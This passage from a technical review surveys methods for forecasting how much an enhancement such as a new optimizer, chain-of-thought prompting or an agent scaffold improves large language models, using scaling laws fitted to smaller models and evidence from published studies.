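Checkpoints are less suitable when the enhancement's benefit is only a percent or two. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss, so a checkpoint from the middle is not equivalent to a completed shorter run. Lourie and colleagues found that the squared error of their predictions fell by 98% when they let the learning rate decay fully. An optimizer that gains most of its advantage early or late in a run would also show a different benefit at a checkpoint than at the end.

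The runs should vary in the ratio of tokens to parameters as well as in size, as *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) argues. If every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, N and D rise together, and a fit can hardly separate the loss due to a small model from the loss due to too little text. Separating them matters for an enhancement that affects mainly one of the two, but it matters less if the large model will use the same ratio as the small ones. In the tests in *Skaling*, simple power laws fitted to one ratio at a time had an average error of 0.77% near the compute-optimal ratio, slightly lower than the new formula's 0.88%.

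The formula can matter as much as the data. On the same 112 runs, the two-term law of Hoffmann and colleagues had an error of about 2.3%, which is 3.9 times that of the new law. Near the optimal ratio, the two-term law's error was 3.5%. *Skaling* fitted every law to the same lower-compute runs, so the difference comes from the formulas.

### Why separate fits are unstable

The obvious way to compare two training methods is to fit the law's five constants A, α, B, β and E to each, where α and β are the exponents for parameters and tokens. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* with AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, and four newer optimizers. In over 250 runs, they trained models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens per parameter. The models came from two families, patterned on the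 open models OLMo and LLaMA. They tuned every setting at the smallest size and searched again for the best learning rate at each larger size.

To measure the stability of a fit, they removed one run, refitted the law to the rest, and repeated this for every run. The table gives the results for the OLMo family, with the standard deviation across the refits:

| Optimizer | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
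| AdamW | 4966 ± 4612 | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 1084 ± 453 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 2.11 ± 0.03 |
| Muon | 1148 ± 133 | 0.40 ± 0.01 | 110 ± 80 | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 1.90 ± 0.01 |
| Scion | 449 ± 541 | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 58 ± 28 | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 1.80 ± 0.11 |
| Shampoo | 3580 ± 4024 | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 96 ± 973 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.07 |
| SOAP | 2175 ± 4723 | 0.44 ± 0.05 | 75 ± 83 | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.23 |

Removing a single run can change A by as much as 100%, yet the fitted curves hardly move, because a change in A can be offset by a change in α, and likewise for B and β. For example, SOAP's fitted values are A = 2,175 and α = 0.44. Raising α to 0.49, A to 5,040 and E by 0.04 changes the predicted loss by no more than about 0.014, or roughly half a percent, anywhere between 50 million and 1.5 billion parameters. A little noise can therefore determine which set of constants fits better. Choshen and colleagues saw the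 same coupling across more than 40 model families, where three combinations of the five constants accounted for 99.5% of the variation between families.

The trade-off has little effect on predictions within the measured range but can make extrapolations badly wrong. For a model with 500 million parameters and 50 billion tokens, the constants in the table give a loss of about 2.47 with AdamW and 2.45 with Scion, but they are too heavily rounded to resolve such a small difference. For a model 100 times larger with 100 times the text, they give 2.15 and 1.96. According to the fit, AdamW cannot reach 1.96 at any scale because its irreducible loss, E, is 2.11, so the forecast CEG is infinite. Nearly all of this forecast benefit comes from the difference between the two optimizers' fitted values of E, which are both uncertain.

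### Sharing the exponents

Volkova and colleagues replaced the separate laws with one that all the optimizers share:

L = A/(ρN·N)^α + B/(ρD·D)^β + E

Each optimizer has just two constants of its own. The factor ρN is its parameter efficiency: a value of 1.1 means that it does as well as AdamW would with a model 10% larger. The factor ρD is its data efficiency, so a value of 2 is worth as much as doubling the text. The fitting takes three steps:

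1. Fit A, α, B, β and E to the AdamW runs, with ρN and ρD set to 1.
2. Hold these five constants fixed.
3. For each other optimizer, fit only ρN and ρD to that optimizer's runs.

A reference optimizer is necessary because a change in ρN has exactly the same effect on the formula as a change in A. The fitted values were:

| Optimizer | ρN, OLMo | ρD, OLMo | ρN, LLaMA | ρD, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
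| Muon | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 2.08 ± 0.08 | 1.02 ± 0.01 | 1.41 ± 0.08 |
| Scion | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 1.99 ± 0.13 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 1.73 ± 0.09 |
| Shampoo | 0.95 ± 0.06 | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 0.99 ± 0.07 | 1.16 ± 0.13 |
| SOAP | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 2.57 ± 0.25 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 1.75 ± 0.13 |

The newer optimizers improve token efficiency but leave parameter efficiency roughly unchanged. The advantage depends on the model family and its training text. The token-efficiency factors don't account for how long each training step takes. When Volkova and colleagues measured training in hours instead of tokens for the OLMo models, SOAP's factor fell from 2.57 to 1.44.

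In the hold-out test, both kinds of law were fitted to models with fewer than a billion parameters and then used to predict the losses at 1.5 billion. The shared law had less than half the error of the separate fits. This is encouraging, but the extrapolation was short. The largest model in the fit had about 760 million parameters, so the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed only about four times as much compute at the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

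The shared law is stable, but it cannot show a benefit that grows or fades with scale, whatever the data look like. If developers divide their compute optimally, it gives a CEG of ρN × ρD at every scale, which for Muon is about 2.0 in one family and 1.4 in the other. There are also signs that the law's assumption is wrong. Within the measured range of the OLMo family, the shared law's error for the four newer optimizers was at least 15 times that of the separate fits. Volkova and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which the saving in data shrank as models grew.

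Their own theory also gives reason to doubt the shared law. They analyse a simplified mathematical problem in which the loss falls as a power of the number of training steps, and a faster optimizer has a larger exponent. To reconcile this with the shared law, they assume that a further transformation, different for each optimizer, connects the simplified loss to the measured one. The shared law is still a sensible default. A forecaster can fit it first, then let the exponent differ between optimizers, and keep the separate exponents only if they improve the predictions for held-out models.

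### Fitting the difference directly

Choshen and colleagues named scaling laws for the difference between two training choices as an open question. When both curves have the same E, the mathematics is simple. Write L₀ for the baseline's loss and L₁ for the enhanced model's loss at the same compute C. In the single-compute notation, where α and β are the exponents of the baseline and enhanced curves,

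ln[(L₀ − E)/(L₁ − E)] = ln(a/b) + (β − α)·ln C

A developer can plot the left side against ln C and fit a straight line, whose slope is the difference between the exponents. A flat line means a constant CEG. The fit needs two constants plus a value for E. When E is small, noise that affects both members of a pair equally cancels.

*Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for a company that already runs a full-size model and wants to know whether a change would improve it. The company can measure the baseline's loss at full size, so it only needs to extrapolate the changed model's loss. Chen, Su and colleagues train the changed model at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full size, with the training data cut in proportion, which takes about 55% of the compute of one full run. Taking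 logarithms turns the power law into a straight line, so ordinary regression gives a probability distribution for the full-size loss. They accept the change if it has more than a 90% probability of lowering the loss by more than 1%.

They applied the method to over 40 changes in systems that recommend films or predict clicks on advertisements. In one film-recommendation model, as they added runs, the estimated probability that a change helps moved towards 100% for helpful changes and towards zero for harmful ones. The method also handled crossovers. Adding each film's genre to the prompts of a Llama-based model made it worse with little training data but better with the full amount, so a single small test would have rejected a useful change. The method failed on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, whose losses stopped following a power law when the genres were added. The largest runs were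 half of full size, which takes a quarter of the compute, so these predictions extend to only four times the compute of the largest run. A forecast for a model that nobody has trained, with or without the change, must also include the uncertainty in the baseline.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) instead fits two alternatives jointly, repeating a limited supply of text and paraphrasing it, and tests whether they differ. The fit estimates a ceiling on the benefit of each, and resampling the runs and refitting 200 times gave a 95% interval for each ceiling. Paraphrasing had the higher ceiling for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition had the higher ceiling for models above about 190 million. Between those sizes, the intervals overlapped. Requiring that the intervals not overlap is stricter than necessary. One can instead calculate the difference between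 the two ceilings in every refit and check whether the interval for that difference includes zero.

### From loss to accuracy in two steps

Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with equal loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same data, and they warn that this breaks down when the data change. A data filter changes the training data, so a developer forecasting its benefit needs to predict benchmark scores, not just loss.

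Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, do this in two steps. They first predict a task loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, using the two-term law in N and D. They then convert the task loss into accuracy with an S-curve:

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here L is the task loss, L₀ is the midpoint of the curve, and a, b and k set its height, floor and steepness. (These constants are unrelated to those in the loss curves above.) The fit used a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four different amounts of text. All the models' points fall close to a single S-curve, so the second step can also use checkpoints. Including them gave about 1,400 points per benchmark.

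The targets were two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train both targets, and the larger target used about 200 times as much compute as the largest run on the ladder. On four of eight benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the predicted accuracy was within 2 points of the actual accuracy for both models. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. Predicting accuracy directly from N and D, without first predicting task loss, gave average errors of more than 30 points.

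The worst results were on ARC, a set of school science questions, where the first step overestimated the task loss by up to 16%. Errors tended to be larger on benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a small model, so a developer can identify some of the unpredictable benchmarks in advance.

An average error of 4 points is impressive for a single model but large compared with an enhancement that adds 5 points. The errors on the two curves may partly cancel, but only a hold-out test of the gap between them can establish this. The second step, from loss to accuracy, also needs to be fitted separately with and without the enhancement. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, raises accuracy at the same loss, so an S-curve fitted to the baseline would predict no benefit.

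### Do fitted curves make better decisions?

A developer who only wants to know which of two options is better might not need to fit curves. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this for training data in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 collections of text, 14 model sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters, and three random starts for each combination. In each pair of collections, they counted the one with the higher average score on ten benchmarks at the largest size as better. They checked how often comparing smaller models would have identified the same collection.

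Ranking the collections by the scores of 150-million-parameter models ordered about 80% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, these models need about 2% of the compute of the billion-parameter ones. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to models of several sizes, most of them variants of the two-step method. None ordered more pairs correctly than ranking by a single size did with the same compute.

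Fitted curves should be able to predict when one collection will overtake another at a larger size, which a ranking at a single size cannot do. The trends often crossed, although noise makes true crossovers hard to identify. But extrapolating a separate curve for each collection adds error to every comparison, and in this experiment the added error seems to have cancelled out the advantage. The fits could also have been better, since they used a single random start and one ratio of tokens to parameters, with settings taken from rules of thumb rather than a search at each size.

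Using a better metric helped more than fitting curves did. Accuracy records only whether the model ranked the right answer first, while the probability it assigns to that answer changes smoothly even when the model still gets the question wrong. Using that probability to measure the small models raised the share of correct decisions on two programming benchmarks from near chance to about 80%. On the benchmarks that responded best, models with 0.01% of the target model's compute were enough to get more than 80% of decisions right.

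When choosing between two data sets, it is hard to do better than comparing them at one well-measured small model size. But that comparison doesn't estimate how many points the better set will add to a large model, or how much compute it will save. Those estimates still require fitting a curve to each set, and a pair of curves is worth trusting if it has predicted the gap between the sets at a model size left out of the fit.

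## Can the effect of a prompting technique be predicted from weaker models?

Prompting techniques take less compute to study than other enhancements, because a forecaster can fit both curves to models that other people have already trained. But small models once seemed to give no indication of how chain-of-thought prompting, the best-known technique, would affect large ones. Wei and colleagues reported in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that it improved scores only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have forecast no benefit, or even harm.

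Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and it appears suddenly beyond some scale. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps result from the choice of metric. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model's success on each step is independent of the others. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 3% of such problems, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 59%. Steady progress on single steps therefore looks like a jump when only the final answer is scored. This may also be why chain of thought starts to help abruptly, since written reasoning is of little use unless nearly every step is correct.

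The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump in performance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer and still saw sudden improvement on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. They also note that users often care about an all-or-nothing result, whether or not it improves smoothly.

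Testing too few models can also make a smooth improvement look like a jump. If five models are spread over several orders of magnitude in compute, none of them may fall on the slope of a steep but smooth S-curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) filled these gaps with dozens of public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They then fitted curves with and without chain of thought, which is nearly the same analysis that Davidson and colleagues had proposed about five months earlier.

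### Putting 77 models on one scale

Training compute is a poor common scale for models from different developers. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took 4.6 times as much training compute as Meta's Llama-2 7B, but it scores 31% on MMLU and Llama-2 7B scores 44%. Ruan and colleagues therefore used ability, as measured by standard benchmarks, in place of compute. They call the result an observational scaling law. It takes four steps:

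1. Collect the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness.
2. Reduce each model's scores to three numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃, with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sums of the scores that account for most of the differences between models.
3. Fit an S-curve that relates the three numbers to the score on the task of interest.
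4. Express the result as the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to do equally well.

Three components are enough because benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. The three components account for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone accounts for nearly 80%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within a model family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but their abilities can be measured on the same scale.

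The S-curve in step 3 is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + c

where the weights w and the constant c come from the fit. For the Llama-2 models, z is close to a straight line in log compute, p·log C + q. Any other model's "Llama-2-equivalent" compute is then the value of C at which this line reaches that model's z.

To measure a prompting technique, Ruan and colleagues fit the S-curve once to scores without the technique and once to scores with it.

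### The test on arithmetic problems

Ruan and colleagues ran their main test on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that they had left out of the benchmarks used to derive the components. They compared prompts containing eight examples with written-out reasoning to prompts whose examples gave no reasoning. They also compared self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several chains of reasoning (here five), with sampling a single chain.

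They fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, which used 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. They then predicted the scores of 30 models above that limit, the largest of which, Llama-3 70B, used 75 times as much. The appendix reports mean squared errors. Their square roots give a typical error in points:

| Curve fitted against | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Chain of thought with voting |
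|---|---|---|---|
| Three ability components | 2.7 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Training compute | 6.1 | 19 | 19 |
| Number of parameters | 11 | 44 | 47 |

Measuring ability instead of compute cut the error on the chain-of-thought curve by almost two thirds. Results from the weaker models alone were enough to predict that chain of thought would help the stronger ones a lot.

The fitted curves also give the size of the benefit. If x is the base-10 logarithm of Llama-2-equivalent compute, in units of 10^21 FLOP, then z is 1.09x − 4.77 for direct answers and 2.04x − 5.53 for chain of thought. For voting, z is 2.19x − 5.74, against 1.97x − 5.58 for one sampled chain. For models on the Llama-2 line, these formulas give:

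| Training compute | Direct score | Chain-of-thought score | Gain from chain of thought | CEG of chain of thought | Gain from voting | CEG of voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10^22 (Llama-2 7B) | 6.5% | 16.7% | 10 points | 10 | 4 points | 1.4 |
| 8.4 × 10^23 (Llama-2 70B) | 17.0% | 60.7% | 44 points | 71 | 12 points | 1.8 |
| 8.4 × 10^24 | 37.9% | 92.2% | 54 points | 530 | 5 points | 2.3 |

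The CEG of chain of thought grows more than sevenfold with each tenfold rise in compute, while the CEG of voting grows by about 30%. The GSM8K curves for direct answers and chain of thought cross at about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and below that point the fit gives direct answers a very slight advantage. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues saw in small models, but the fitted curves have no sudden break.

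The CEG of 530 is much less reliable than the scores beside it. It implies that a Llama-2 model answering directly would need over 4 × 10^27 FLOP to reach 92%. The direct-answer S-curve was fitted mostly to models near its bottom, so a small change in its slope would change the CEG enormously.

A researcher with a new prompt doesn't need to test all 47 models, because 12 well-chosen ones gave nearly the same accuracy. Ruan and colleagues chose subsets by searching for the combination of model families that should give the smallest prediction error, which requires only the models' standard benchmark scores. On the chain-of-thought curve, 12 models picked at random gave a typical error of 23 points, and eight well-chosen ones still gave 16. For future work, the paper recommends a different set of 12, drawn from all 77 models and including some as large as Falcon 180B.

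### Each curve was scored, but not the gain

Ruan and colleagues report an error for each curve but not for the difference between them, which is the forecast benefit. The two published errors only set limits on the error in that difference. The typical error in the gain from chain of thought would be 4.2 points if both curves missed in the same direction for every model, 9.6 points if they always missed in opposite directions, and 7.4 points if the misses were unrelated.

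Any of these is small next to a gain of 44 points. Voting is a harder case, because its predicted gain never exceeds about 12 points and its curve has a typical error of 7.5 points. The errors may largely cancel, since a model that reasons unusually well should beat both predictions, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

The plotted gap can also mislead because each fit has its own weights, so the same model can have two different Llama-2-equivalent compute values. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model trained largely on synthetic text, is at 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP on the direct-answer axis and 1.3 × 10^24 on the chain-of-thought axis. Reading both curves at the lower value gives a gain of 39 points, but applying each formula to Phi-2's own benchmark scores gives 54. A forecaster should therefore calculate the direct-answer and chain-of-thought scores separately and then subtract.

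MMLU has more than three times as much weight in the chain-of-thought formula as in the direct-answer formula, and HumanEval, a programming test, has about a third more. Ruan and colleagues infer that improving a model's general knowledge and coding will increase the benefit of chain of thought, while improving its common sense may not. This is plausible, but individual weights are hard to interpret when benchmark scores rise together. For example, the chain-of-thought formula gives a multilingual common-sense test a large negative weight, but getting better at common sense in several languages is unlikely to make a model worse at arithmetic.

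A more basic limitation is that the formulas used the actual benchmark scores of the 30 stronger models. If a model already has benchmark scores, it is usually easier to try the prompt on it than to forecast the result. If nobody has trained the model yet, the forecaster must first predict its scores, for example by extrapolating how ability grows with compute in its model family, and this adds an error that the test didn't measure. The test does show that the benefit of chain of thought depends on general ability in a regular way.

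### Later models and a second benchmark

Ruan and colleagues used three components partly because that number gave the best predictions, which also made the test results look somewhat better. With four components, the chain-of-thought curve fitted the weaker models more closely, but its typical error on the stronger models was 17 points. With one component, the error was 14 points.

Such choices can't improve predictions made before the data exist. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published fitted formulas, including ones for direct answers, chain of thought and voting on GSM8K. Four months later they checked them on 20 newer models from eight families. With those models included, the typical error was 5.1 points for direct answers, 7.7 for chain of thought and 7.5 for voting. The curves for the two prompting techniques remained accurate, and most of the deterioration was in the direct-answer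 baseline. Curves based on training compute had errors of 9 to 21 points.

The advantage of the observational method on GSM8K does not carry over to every benchmark. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the ability components predicted performance with direct answers to within a typical error of 5.5 points, compared with 8.1 for training compute. For chain of thought, compute was clearly the better predictor, with an error of 5.7 points compared with 9.8. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over many tasks removes noise and so makes compute a better predictor. The comparison is not exact, because the compute-based fit leaves out models whose training compute is unknown.

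The benefit was also smaller. On BIG-Bench Hard, according to the formulas, chain of thought adds 5 points at the compute of Llama-2 7B and 19 points at the compute of Llama-2 70B, with CEGs of 2.6 and 5.1. In the Anthropic models, Davidson and colleagues had seen the benefit grow noticeably with scale only on algebra problems. A steep trend in arithmetic is therefore weak evidence about other subjects, and a forecaster needs a separate pair of curves for each kind of task.

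Ruan and colleagues applied the same method to agents, predicting the AgentBench scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from weaker models to within about 1.5 points. That is impressive, but they tested very few held-out models. All the scores came from models working as agents, so the result doesn't show how much an agent program adds.

### How weak were the weaker models?

Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, object that such studies usually fit their S-curves to some models that are already past the jump. The objection applies to the GSM8K test, where Ruan and colleagues divided the models by training compute. The 47 "weaker" models therefore include Phi-2, for which the fitted formula gives a chain-of-thought score of 69%. The test shows that the lower and middle parts of the curve can predict the top, but not that anyone could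 have predicted the benefit when no available model had yet gained from the technique.

Ruan and colleagues came closer to that situation with four BIG-Bench tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, where they found smooth S-curves. On some of these tasks, models scoring only slightly above chance were enough to predict where scores would begin to rise sharply. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value because so many models below the original limit already had near-perfect scores. The method failed on a fifth task, writing words in a phonetic alphabet, where the typical error was 31 points. They suspect that the standard benchmarks don't measure the skills involved. A prompting technique that relies on a skill those benchmarks don't measure would be equally hard to forecast.

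Wu and Lo propose a way to forecast the jump using only models from before it. They sorted multiple-choice questions by difficulty and scored 56 models by the probability given to the right answer. On the easy questions, performance rose with scale, then fell, then rose again. On the hard ones, it fell before it rose, partly because mid-sized models made errors such as overlooking a "not". These opposite trends cancel out, so overall performance stays flat until both groups improve. Wu and Lo fit a separate curve to each group, extend both to larger models, and convert their average into accuracy. They report that this captured the later jump on three datasets. However, they located each jump by eye, using results that a real forecaster would not have, and GSM8K's free-form answers would need a different measure.

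### Using extra training to find the starting point

Snell and colleagues try to predict when models will gain an ability, using only models that still perform near chance when prompted. They finetune these models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Finetuned models start to succeed at a lower level of general ability than prompted ones, and more examples lower that level further. By measuring how the level rises as they reduce the number of examples, they can estimate what it would be with only the few that fit in a prompt.

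They describe performance with a line that is flat and then bends upward:

performance = A·max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score before the ability appears, and A is the slope afterwards. E(D) is the loss at which improvement begins when the model is finetuned on D examples, not the irreducible loss. It follows the law E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C, whose constants come from the same fit. The forecast comes from setting D to the number of examples in the prompt.

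Snell and colleagues tested their method by finetuning checkpoints of an open model with 3 billion parameters and predicting when models with 7 and 13 billion would start to succeed. On all four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. By discarding the later checkpoints, they found that the method could predict success ahead by a factor of about 4 in compute on MMLU and GSM8K, but only about 2 on the other two. They compare this with OpenAI's prediction of some of GPT-4's scores from models with a thousandth of its compute, though the smaller models already had some success on those tasks.

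An error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues estimated when Llama-2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which the 70-billion-parameter model scores 0.16%. They predicted that this would happen at a loss 0.15 lower than that model's, which would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama-2 model of that size, so Snell and colleagues could not check the forecast.

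The method predicts when a task becomes possible under one kind of prompt, not how much a better prompt adds. A forecaster could in principle run it twice, finetuning once on bare answers and once on answers with written-out reasoning, and compare the points at which models start to improve. Snell and colleagues made a similar comparison for training data, using only small models that still scored near chance on MMLU. They correctly predicted which of two text collections would lead to success at a higher loss, and so with less capable models. But they predicted only the order in which the two collections would start to produce improvement. Predicting the size of the benefit afterwards would still require fitting curves to models that have begun to succeed.

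## Do prompts and agent scaffolds help newer models as much?

Extending a curve fitted to older models assumes that developers will train newer ones in much the same way, but they often have good reason not to. If a prompt improves a model's answers, developers can train the next model to behave that way without the prompt. OpenAI's o1, for example, writes out its reasoning whether or not the user asks for it. The score without the prompt then rises towards the score with it, so the prompt adds little.

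Absorption can make a forecast of the gain wrong even if the forecast of the enhanced score stays accurate. When Ruan and colleagues checked their formulas on newer models, the error grew mainly for direct answers. Absorption would be expected to cause this pattern, but the published errors don't show whether those models scored above or below the prediction.

### Why a gain can shrink

A gain in percentage points can also shrink because the benchmark is nearly solved, or because the enhancement helps larger models less. Comparing the odds of a right answer helps to distinguish these causes. If a prompt takes an older model from 50% to 80% and a stronger one from 90% to 97.3%, the odds rise fourfold both times, so the flat top of the S-curve explains the whole decline in points.

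If the stronger model instead goes from 75% to 80%, the odds rise by only a third, and the ceiling is not the explanation. But these two scores can't show whether training has replaced the prompt or whether the prompt does less for any larger model. That takes a different comparison:

| Cause of the smaller gain | Effect on the odds | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark near its ceiling | multiplied by the same factor as before | harder questions of the same kind bring the gain back |
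| Absorption | multiplied by a smaller factor | the gain differs between old and new training methods at the same size and compute |
| True change with scale | multiplied by a smaller factor | the gain differs between sizes trained with the same method |

To separate the effects of size and training, an experiment could use models of two sizes, each trained with and without the method suspected of making the enhancement less useful, and test all four with and without the enhancement. Public comparisons usually use successive releases, which differ in size, data and training method at once. Training can also make an enhancement more useful, since a model trained to use tools may gain more from a scaffold that provides them.

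### How far has the baseline moved?

Zhang and colleagues fitted S-curves that only the top 2% of public models exceed at a given pretraining compute. These curves show how far the baseline has moved. Most of the models had gone through post-training, which is further training on instructions, preferences or particular subjects, so the estimated limit includes whatever improvements developers had built in by then.

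The fitting procedure penalizes a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, so the curve sits near the top of the points. Fitting only the best model at each level would have been less reliable. For example, one variant of Llama 3.2 1B, possibly overfitted to the benchmark, scored 48% on hard mathematics problems, while the next-best variant scored 8%.

At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated limit is 83% on an instruction-following test, 70% on BIG-Bench Hard, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 54% on the hard mathematics problems, and 42% on the science questions of GPQA.

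To test the curve's stability, Zhang and colleagues split the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. On BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and a test of multistep reasoning, the share of newer models below the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This measure barely detects a curve that is too high, because even if every model fell below the curve, the share would be only 2 points off. But a second error measure, which does penalize a curve for being too high, was also steady. The check covered only levels of compute found in both periods, so it supports applying the curve to later models more than to larger ones.

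In mathematics, newer models kept beating the old curve. The limit rose mainly at high compute and little at low compute, so the baseline did not simply shift left by a constant factor. Pretrained models without post-training were far below the limit in mathematics and instruction-following but close to it on MMLU-Pro.

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* pooled results from over 100 papers, tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that chain-of-thought prompting produced large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, direct answers were almost as accurate as chain-of-thought answers unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. The baseline has therefore improved most in mathematics, where the prompt also helped most. This is only circumstantial evidence that newer models have absorbed the prompt's benefit, because Zhang and colleagues did not test each model with and without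 the prompt.

### Relying on written steps

Other evidence seems to suggest that written reasoning matters more as models grow. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested 25 open models, including several checkpoints of the same models, on an artificial puzzle. Each model tracked four lettered boxes through 2 to 24 swaps and wrote down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the final answer followed from the wrong arrangement, the model had relied on the written steps.

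In the Qwen3 family, reliance rose from 16–18% at 0.6 billion parameters to 97–100% at 14 billion. An S-curve in the logarithm of model size fitted the rise well, with its midpoint near 1 billion parameters. Much of the rise reflects skill at tracking swaps, since a model without that skill can't carry a wrong arrangement forward correctly either. But among the 12 models that were reasonably good at the task, reliance increased with size even on problems where the model had got the earlier steps right.

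A model may depend on every step it writes and still gain nothing from a prompt that asks for those steps, because it already writes them unprompted. Heavy reliance on written steps therefore does not mean that the prompt still helps.

The study does provide evidence against another kind of absorption, in which larger models learn to do the steps internally. When Xin allowed only a final answer, the capable models averaged 4.1% on problems with four or more swaps, about the same as the 4.2% expected from guessing. On two-swap problems, however, the direct score of the post-trained Qwen3 models rose from 9% at the smallest size to 58% at the largest.

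The 14-billion-parameter model solved nearly everything when it wrote out its steps, which raised its score by about 42 points on two-swap problems and 96 points on 24-swap problems. The benefit evidently depends on how hard the task is for the model, so a forecast based on easy problems would miss the benefit that remains on hard ones. The puzzle is only one kind of task, though, and Xin switched off Qwen3's long-reasoning mode.

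### Scaffolds for programming

A scaffold, also called a harness, is a program that calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools and memory. Even a model trained to use tools well needs a program to run them. Most studies therefore use a minimal scaffold as the baseline, as Davidson and colleagues suggested.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, collected such gains from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair. The minimal scaffold is mini-SWE-agent, which lets the model issue commands and little else:

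| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the minimal scaffold | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Gain from SWE-agent | 9.6 points | 4.1 points | – |
| Gain from OpenHands | 13.6 points | 5.5 points | – |
| Gain from a scaffold with added tools | 10.4 points | 7.5 points | 5.6 points |

Every gain is smaller for the stronger models. OpenHands multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.3 for Claude 4 Sonnet, so an ordinary ceiling effect does not fully explain the decline. However, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the individual gains are rough estimates.

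*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, shows a similar narrowing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The second range mixes two models and covers only three scaffolds, compared with six for the first, which weakens the comparison.

Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full commercial-style scaffold, with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models. On 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points (roughly 18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 points (8 tasks) with the strongest. With the DeepSeek models, the advantage was small for the weakest, larger for the middle ones and only 0.6 points for the newest, V4-Pro.

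V4-Pro solved 34% of the tasks with either scaffold, far below a perfect score. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on this popular kind of task, which would be absorption. Their experiment can't confirm this because the models also differ in many other ways.

The trend reversed on less familiar work. OpenCode helped mainly the more capable models on ProgramBench, which requires a model to write a whole program from scratch, and on GitTaskBench, which has varied tasks that draw on existing code. On all 200 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode added 8.8 points for the strongest Qwen model and 7.3 for V4-Pro. A forecaster who had seen only the repair tasks would have expected almost no gain for V4-Pro.

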